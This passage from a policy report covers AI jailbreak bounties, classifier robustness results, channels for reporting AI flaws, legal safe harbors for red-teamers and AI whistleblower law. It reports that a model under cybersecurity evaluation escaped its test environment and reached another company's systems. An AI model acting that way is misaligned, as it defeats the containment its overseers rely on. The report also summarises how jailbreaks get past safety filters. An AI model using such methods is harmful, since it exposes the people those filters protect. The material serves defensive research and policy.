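None of the 113 reports included answers to all ten questions, though nine included answers to more than six. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour.

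Many of the best reports exploited the automated scoring more than they defeated the filters. One report seemed to have answered everything, but the cause was a bug in the surrounding software that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. That bug could be fixed like any other software error.

The bounty showed that a filter could resist a long search, but the prototype was much too strict to use. It refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

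A later version was far more practical. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. These results came from automated tests, so they don't show whether the later version, with its low refusal rate, would match the prototype's record in the bounty.

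Even a small rise in refusals affects many people. On a hypothetical service with a million conversations a day, a rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 extra refusals daily. These would be unevenly spread across topics, since Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours over a week trying to get a filtered model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them succeeded on all eight, each in the last two days, and shared the $55,000 mentioned earlier. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

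An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have updated them as attacks came in. Still, members of the public found a universal jailbreak within a week, after selected testers had found none in two months. The tests differed too much to say why, but the demonstration shows that one group's failure to find a jailbreak is little guarantee that the next group will fail too.

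### What the later versions showed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of the original design, then tests of three replacements. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if the model's answers to more than five of eight questions have at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
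|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter that sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
| A two-stage filter that also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None in about 1,700 hours |

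The final design also costs much less to run. Anthropic reports that it added about 1 per cent to computing costs and wrongly refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests during a month of real use. At that rate, the imaginary service with a million conversations a day would wrongly refuse 500 of them.

The improvement in security is less certain than the reduction in cost. If the final design had been as easy to break as the original, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, and there would have been about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none. The designs also protected different models, and for the third design the researchers changed the questions and the way they paid participants. The results suggest that the filter became stronger, but there were too few jailbreaks to estimate by how much.

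The third design shows more clearly that relying on a bounty alone can make a filter seem safer than it is. Bounty participants did not find a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, which it normally answered correctly 74 per cent of the time. Under two kinds of attack, its score fell to 32 and 49 per cent. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

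Outsiders know little about what Anthropic's continuing bounty has found since. Anthropic publishes no results alongside the programme's terms, and its non-disclosure agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already resolved. The public therefore can't tell how often the company receives universal jailbreaks.

### How long does an expert need?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. For questions about biological misuse, the experts broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them over seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack.

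But the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the improvement was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others' took about five hours.

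In an earlier contest, more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. This is encouraging for bounties, because it means money and attention can make models safer. It also means that a company can neglect safety while its models improve in other ways.

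Making a system harder to break stops people who lack time or skill, and gives the developer longer to notice everyone else. It can also delay a dangerous ability from becoming easy to get and widely available, and the institute argues that society can use the delay to prepare. If an expert charged $200 an hour, breaking the second system would have cost $1,400, which would deter a bored teenager but not a criminal group. Only the first attacker has to do the work, since anyone who receives the finished jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it.

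A long search that finds no universal jailbreak sets a limit on how easy they can be to find. If people find them at a steady average rate, then after 1,700 hours without one, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no more than about one in 570 hours. One person working full time would need about 14 weeks to put in 570 hours, and a determined group could easily put in that much time.

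The calculation also assumes that future attackers have the same skills and tools as past testers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that once took a specialist days to break may take far less human effort to break with such a tool.

### Why several companies can share a flaw

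Developers train their models on much of the same public text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so the models probably share some weaknesses. Many products also run on another company's model and inherit its weaknesses. In April 2025, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "systemic" because they worked on several companies' services.

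One vendor replied to CERT/CC that it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. That may be right, but the classification doesn't change the danger to users of the affected services.

Fixing a flaw in one AI model does less good when other models share it. If one jailbreak works on five chatbots and a single developer blocks it, that developer's product is safer, but an attacker can switch to one of the other four. A flaw in a shared software component can also affect many products, but the component's maintainer can often write one patch for all of them, while competing AI developers each have to train and test their own fix.

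Flaws in open-weight models are even harder to fix, because the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model for anyone to download. The developer can release a safer version later but can't change or delete the copies people already have. Someone who runs a copy on their own machine can switch off any filter and has no account for the developer to suspend. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

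People keep old copies of ordinary software too, but they have a reason to update if a flaw puts their own data at risk. Somebody who wants forbidden answers will keep the old model, so the best chance to deal with such a flaw is before release. The institute reports early evidence that removing some dangerous material from the training data can stop a model from learning harmful skills while leaving useful ones intact, but it is still unclear how well this works in practice.

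### What a 90-day deadline achieves

In software, a 90-day deadline gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason to finish it. Users then learn from the published report why they should install the patch. If the maker misses the deadline, users can at least stop using the product.

Anthropic had its new Fable 5 filter ready in under three weeks, so 90 days should be enough to block one reported technique, at least for a developer that already runs filters. But if the report concerns a general weakness that nobody knows how to remove, the developer won't have a fix by the deadline.

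Publishing can still help at that point. Businesses that use the model can restrict what it does, and other developers can test their own models for the same weakness. Attackers may already know about it, in which case keeping it secret mainly prevents defenders from learning of it. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's claim that it has fixed a flaw. A researcher quoted in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic marked his jailbreak as resolved, but that the same prompts still worked months later. This is one person's account, and the jailbreak shares its name with one in CERT/CC's 2025 notice, so it may have been public for over a year.

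His complaint also shows that "resolved" needs a clearer definition when applied to a model. A jailbreak that used to work nine times in ten and now works once in fifty is much less dangerous, but a finder who keeps trying can still make it work. A developer could avoid the argument by publishing the success rate before and after the fix, for both the original prompt and reworded versions.

The case for withholding details of a flaw is strongest when the person who uses the flaw is also the person who wants to cause harm. A working jailbreak prompt may take no skill to use, and potential victims can't protect themselves by installing an update. If the prompt also works on other companies' models, publishing it exposes all of them at once. Waiting longer doesn't help with open-weight models, because nobody will ever be able to repair every copy.

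Finders can avoid part of this conflict by publishing a warning without the working prompt. After 90 days, they could name the affected models, the kind of harm, the success rate and the developer's response, and give the prompt only to developers and trusted testers. Alt Security took a similar approach when it told *Newsweek* that dozens of flaws existed but kept the unfixed ones private. Such a warning puts public pressure on the developer without giving attackers the prompt, though a skilled reader could recreate some jailbreaks from just a general description.

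When to disclose a flaw, and in how much detail, should depend mainly on whether the people at risk can act on the information. Someone whose agent is open to prompt injection can disconnect it from their email, and a hospital can stop using a chatbot that gives wrong doses, so waiting 90 days to tell them may be too long. Knowing about a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon wouldn't help the potential victims protect themselves, so the working details should stay private even after the deadline.

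## What happens to an outside researcher who reports a flaw?

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to help someone stalk a former partner. All three companies need to know, and so do the businesses that have built products on those models. With ordinary software, the researcher could report the flaw once to a coordinating body, which would contact every company involved. With an AI flaw, the researcher will probably have to report to each company separately, and each report may amount to admitting to breaking that company's terms of service.

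### Where the report can go

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al.) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, using forms accessed between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Reporting system | What it covers | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports? | Process for sharing reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
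| Google AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
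| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty platform | Flaws in any company's AI | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Failures that have appeared in the news | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC, an independent repository | AI incidents and controversies | 9 | 10 | No | No |
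| OECD framework, not yet a public form | Incidents and hazards | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues identify five problems with reporting flaws. Finders struggle to discover reporting channels, and the channels' scopes and categories don't match. Many forms lack fields for details that engineers need, and organisations rarely share the reports they receive. Finders also get too little guidance about material that is illegal to possess.

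The stalking prompt doesn't fit any of the developers' forms well. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three in its bounty, but it directs reports of forbidden content elsewhere. OpenAI's two forms overlap for some flaws, and its newer Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic takes most jailbreak reports by email. The researcher therefore has to find three channels and will probably earn nothing from any of them.

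Many AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they hadn't known about the existing channels for reporting flaws, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Some people instead post jailbreaks on social media, where attackers may see them before any developer responds.

A researcher who finds the right form may still leave out something important. Claude, for example, comes in several versions, some with an extended thinking mode, and people use it on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product. Developers want to know which version and mode the researcher used, how they accessed it, and in which country, because local law can matter. Of these details, most forms have a field only for the model's name. Only Google and CERT/CC ask about the researcher's publication plans, although a flaw is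 more urgent once attackers can read about it.

Eight of the 12 systems, including three of the four developer forms, have a written process for sharing reports or coordinating disclosure. But there is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so the researcher with the stalking prompt can't assume that a report to Google will reach OpenAI.

The gap in legal guidance mainly concerns sexual images of children. Possessing such an image can be a crime even when a model generated it and the researcher kept it only as evidence, so attaching it to a report could get the researcher into serious legal trouble. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance on this, though Google directs such reports to its channel for illegal content.

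### Coordinators and catalogues

CERT/CC comes closest to being a single place to send the report. It accepts reports about any company's systems, contacts those affected and helps them agree on when to publish. For two jailbreaks it handled in April 2025, CERT/CC published one notice covering several companies' services, with statements from vendors such as DeepSeek. That precedent would help the researcher with the stalking prompt, but it would help less with a hiring model that marks down women, because CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities and the model can cause that harm without being attacked.

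The CVE catalogue gives each software vulnerability a number, so that everyone who discusses or repairs the flaw knows they mean the same one. Authorised organisations issue the numbers for products within their own scope, and MITRE settles disputes. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems, software or data. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses.

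Even if the policy changed, it would be hard to say which versions of a model a CVE number covered or when the flaw was fixed, because fixes are often partial and outsiders can't see when models change. But without a shared number, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may each record the stalking prompt under a different name. An outsider who later reads about three fixes would have no easy way to know that they concern the same flaw.

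AI incident databases record failures so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database draws on news coverage, while AVID takes submissions from users and sorts them into security, ethics and performance. These databases suit harm that is already public. A flaw found before it hurts anyone may never make the news, though that is the best time to report it. A public database is also a bad place for a working jailbreak, since anyone can copy it. Neither database has a process for passing reports to the developers who could fix the flaw.

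### One form for every recipient

FLARE-AI is meant to let someone who finds a flaw write the report only once. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics, nine people from AI developers, and staff from coordination bodies, incident databases and bounty platforms. Some security researchers tried early versions by writing reports about real flaws they had previously found.

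People who find flaws mostly wanted a short reporting form, while those who handle the reports wanted more detail. Academics added that a finder often can't know whether a flaw comes from the training data or from hidden instructions, especially in a closed model. They also suggested rating harm to individuals separately from harm to society, because a chatbot's flattery may seem trivial in one conversation but matter a lot across millions.

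The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, FLARE-AI blocks the report and directs the finder to specialised authorities. It uses the other two answers to sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The stalking prompt would presumably count as a vulnerability, because someone could misuse it but nobody is known to have done so.

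The finder then names the affected systems, and the form displays the relevant companies' usage policies. The form has up to 30 fields but requires only six. Someone reporting a security flaw to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and CERT/CC would have to fill in at least 30 fields across their four forms.

FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the finder's answers, and the finder chooses among dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The system sends the report by email or directly into the recipient's software, in a machine-readable format. It is designed to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only what is safe to make public. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy of the report by default, so a cautious finder can download it and send it personally.

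Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but nobody has yet measured whether it increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination. The trial sessions helped its designers fix confusing terms and add "unknown" as an answer, but did not show what developers will do with the reports. Developers that already ignore the reports they receive could also ignore better-formatted ones.

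The system could even make triage harder. If finders can send a report to dozens of recipients at once, each worthless report will waste time in dozens of places, and curl's experience suggests there will be many of them. Security researchers in the consultation warned about floods of near-identical reports and recommended software that compares reports by meaning rather than exact wording. Sending a working jailbreak to more organisations also creates more places it could leak from.

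### Who decides when to publish?

The researcher also needs a publication date that works for all three companies. If OpenAI blocks the stalking prompt in a week and Google needs two months, publishing after OpenAI's fix would expose people to misuse of Google's model. Waiting for the slowest company leaves the public uninformed for longer, and some flaws may never have a complete fix.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws among everyone affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) describes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would do this. The center would send each report to the companies that supply data, build models, host them or turn them into products, and to government agencies where appropriate. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the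 delay before publication and consider requests for more time. FLARE-AI routes reports, but it has no comparable authority over publication dates.

Until such a centre exists, the finder has to work with each company's rules. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy, under which researchers should not reveal a vulnerability's existence to the public or "a third party" without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. But a third party could be another developer with the same flaw. Anthropic and other companies could fix this by explicitly allowing finders to alert affected developers and CERT/CC at once.

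### Account bans and legal threats

A developer's terms of service usually forbid bypassing safeguards or producing certain content, which a safety test may involve. Longpre and Appel note that broad bans on "reverse engineering" and automatic data collection can also deter research. By March 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often.

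In the one case the paper describes in detail, an artist tested whether Midjourney's images copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company banned his payment cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

The paper withholds details of most other suspensions to protect the researchers, so readers can't estimate how often they happen. Its authors, who include the artist, also relied on their own experience and on talks with colleagues, which probably makes the evidence less representative. But such a sample would leave out people who gave up before starting, so it could understate the deterrent.

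*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate flaws. It warns that this risk gives researchers a reason to choose safer subjects, such as testing text rather than offensive images. Without clear guidance, they may also share their findings too narrowly, perhaps only with close contacts. Much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because people can run them on their own computers without an account. If the paper is right, researchers may be most reluctant to study the flaws that companies most need to hear about.

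A company could also sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It is less clear how the law applies to someone with a valid account who types a forbidden prompt. *A Safe Harbor* points out that OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking when the newspaper tested OpenAI's model to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI was defending itself in that lawsuit, which is very different from suing a safety researcher, but the accusation shows that a company may describe unwelcome testing as hacking.

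The Act also allows criminal charges, but in 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers. Its policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researchers must try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The policy only guides prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

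The policy also leaves some doubt about the stalking prompt, which involves a safety flaw but no intrusion into a computer system. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported that the Justice Department was working on a broader approach. In January 2026, though, HackerOne was still asking companies to act because the department had issued no further guidance.

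### The copyright decision of 2024

Researchers also worry about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Some violations are crimes if the person acts wilfully and for private financial gain. The reference to financial gain might alarm a researcher who hopes to earn a bounty, although a company that invites the test should have little ground to complain.

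Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions to the ban on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Petitioners must prove that the ban will more likely than not interfere with lawful uses of a particular class of works during the next three years (Federal Register, 2024).

Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that petitioners in the 2024 round sought a DMCA exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne supported the petitioners. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption because she thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright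 Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes her conclusion that "an exemption would not ameliorate their concerns".

The Librarian accepted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who stressed that the decision was not a judgement on the merits of the research.

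The decision left researchers without explicit protection against a copyright claim, though it did not make AI testing illegal. The exemptions last three years from 28 October 2024, so the next set is due in October 2027. Perlmutter was right about the most common problem, account suspension, because a copyright exemption can't reopen an account. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help.

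### What a safe harbor would promise

*A Safe Harbor* asks companies for two separate commitments, because protection from lawsuits is of limited use to a researcher who has lost access to the model. In the legal commitment, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their tests as authorised under computer-misuse law, bring no copyright claim against them for bypassing its protections, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

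The other commitment, which the paper calls a technical safe harbor, covers researchers' accounts. A company would try not to penalise researchers, restore accounts it had suspended by mistake, and offer a transparent appeal. It could also let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would receive traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data.

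What happens to a researcher depends largely on who decides whether they acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision entirely for themselves, so a researcher had to rely on the goodwill of a company that the findings might embarrass. Longpre and Appel suggest that companies take legal action only if there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules for testing. That would give researchers much more certainty, as long as the rules are clear.

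OpenAI responded to an early draft of *A Safe Harbor* by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, but exactly which tests qualified remained unclear. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a model policy that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms and supports researchers if others bring claims against them. These promises closely match the legal commitment proposed in 2024. HackerOne's announcement did not mention account suspensions. It named several large customers but did not identify any company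 that had adopted the policy. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the policy because it sells the testing services the policy would encourage.

The policy covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The researcher with the stalking prompt would need OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each to adopt it. A small company that builds a companion app on Claude could authorise tests of its app, but it couldn't promise that Anthropic would tolerate the prompts that reached Claude.

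Governments could fill some of these gaps. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, wants governments to require developers to offer safe harbors. She also notes the 2025 proposal that governments should prefer systems open to outside evaluation when buying AI. This might work faster than new legislation, but it would have little influence on developers that don't sell to governments.

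### Could a criminal claim to be a researcher?

A person who wants help with stalking could send the same prompt as the researcher and, if caught, claim to have been testing the model. Companies might then hesitate to suspend dangerous users for fear of breaking their promise to researchers.

*A Safe Harbor* answers that protection would depend on what people do, whoever they are. Researchers would have to stay within the published scope, report flaws promptly, avoid damage and respect other people's privacy. If they came across private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. Anyone who broke these rules or the criminal law would lose the company's protection. Someone who collected stalking advice and told nobody would struggle to claim that they had followed the rules.

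This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court or company can examine someone's conduct afterwards. It is weaker for account suspensions, which may have to happen within minutes. A person could obtain dangerous instructions, send in a useful report and still keep the instructions. *A Safe Harbor* acknowledges that distinguishing researchers from criminals is the main difficulty with protecting accounts.

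Companies could set different rules for different dangers. For bias, false medical advice or the stalking prompt, they could let people test freely and restore any account suspended by mistake quickly. For biological weapons, they could require advance approval and use preset questions, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Researchers could also register their plans beforehand, which would make it harder for someone caught misusing a model to invent a research project afterward.

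Advance approval has its own drawbacks. *A Safe Harbor* cites researchers who said that personal connections seemed to improve their chances of joining company programmes and that some applicants never received a reply. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-teaming network and assigns their work, which CyberScoop says may be as little as five to ten hours a year. Independent universities could choose researchers more fairly, but they might still overlook talented amateurs.

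### What non-disclosure agreements hide

Researchers who join Anthropic's or OpenAI's private biology bounty receive permission to test and a chance of a large reward, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. This is reasonable because a successful participant has both a working jailbreak and detailed answers to dangerous questions, and publishing either could help someone cause great harm.

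But a non-disclosure agreement can also cover information that would help people protect themselves. Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a jailbreak often works on related models, so other developers may have the same flaw. If the finder can't tell them, they have to discover it themselves, perhaps after an attacker does. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the results when a company cites its bounty as evidence that its safeguards work.

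Many people look for flaws partly to build a reputation, and a discovery they can never mention won't help them get a job or publish a paper. Some may prefer to test without an invitation so they stay free to publish, even though they lose the bounty's legal protection and risk an account ban.

A narrower agreement would keep most of the benefit. After an agreed delay, it could allow the kind of public warning described earlier, which leaves out the working prompt. It could also let the finder immediately share the full details in confidence with CERT/CC and other affected developers. Each additional recipient could leak the prompt, but when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, leaving the other developers unaware seems more dangerous.

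## Should employees be protected or paid for reporting risks?

Outside researchers can test only what a developer has released or agreed to share. Employees may know about problems that prompting the finished product would rarely reveal, such as a manager skipping a planned test, an unreleased model doing something alarming, or the company leaving its worst results out of a published report.

In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned the government.

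### What keeps employees quiet

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and promised to drop such terms from future contracts. But LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the law that let OpenAI demand the promise has not changed.

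That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

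Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report found that employees often don't know that an agreement is unenforceable, so they stay quiet. Many AI companies can also threaten employees' savings as well as their salaries, because they pay staff partly in shares that have no open market, and employees often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

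Employees who report risks also face the threat of dismissal, and the reason for a dismissal is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right, and those colleagues may decide it is safer to say nothing.

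### The protection that already exists

Most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any law, either to the government or inside the company. The section would not protect an employee who told the government about a dangerous model release that broke no law. LawAI gives the example of a developer that releases a model even though its own tests show that, with a little jailbreaking, the model can give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon.

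California partly closed this gap in September 2025 with SB 53, which regulates the largest AI developers. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), SB 53 protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's disclosure rules. Developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

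SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A medical chatbot that might send a dozen people to hospital would not meet that threshold. The law also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of certain safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happened to learn of the risk might not qualify. An earlier draft of the bill, which LawAI reviewed, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

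In November 2025, the European Union launched an online tool that lets anyone anonymously report suspected violations of the AI Act to its AI Office. Cleary Gottlieb explained in January 2026 that the EU's general protection against retaliation would cover these reports from 2 August 2026. Before then, it covered only some AI-related reports, such as those about product safety or personal data. As with section 1102.5, the protection requires that the person report a suspected breach of the law.

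### The "substantial and specific" danger test

Six US senators, three from each party, proposed broader protection in the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true.

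The bill takes this test from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required a catastrophe to be imminent before someone may speak up. Illinois has a similar rule for all employees. A report about the medical chatbot would probably pass, because the danger is serious and an employee could describe exactly how it arises. A report of a general fear that AI is advancing too quickly probably would not.

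The bill also protects people who report an "AI security vulnerability", by which it means a weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. Reporting a jailbreak would be protected only if the jailbreak posed a substantial and specific danger and the company had failed to respond to it. An employee who goes to a regulator on the day they discover a danger might therefore not be protected, since the company could argue that it had not yet had time to respond.

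| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Does it cover conduct that is dangerous but lawful? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | No | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on certain safety risks | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Signed September 2025 |
| EU protection for reports under the AI Act | People who report violations of the Act | No | Due to apply from 2 August 2026 |
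| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current or former | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Pending in the US Senate |

The Senate bill would protect employees who report to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would not give Kokotajlo and his co-signatories everything they wanted. It also does not list other AI developers or CERT/CC, though they may need to know about a flaw that several models share.

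If a company retaliated, the employee could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, double their lost pay, compensation and legal costs. Someone on $300,000 a year who spent a year out of work would get $600,000 plus interest for the lost pay. That is much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked, and Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether a court would treat the loss of equity as retaliation. They suggest adding a sentence to say that it is.

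Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but have two other complaints. (One of them, Koch, runs an organisation that advises AI whistleblowers.) First, companies could not use a contract to waive the bill's protections, but they would face no penalty for writing contracts that could frighten employees out of reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, is stricter. Its Rule 21F-17 lets it penalise a company for imposing an agreement that would stop someone from reporting to the SEC, even if the agreement never silences anyone. One penalty reached $18 million. Second, the bill leaves out unpaid academics and volunteer red-teamers, who can lose their accounts after finding something inconvenient.

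### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced on 15 May 2025 and sent to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the HELP Committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

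Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. The House passed its version of the bill. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December.

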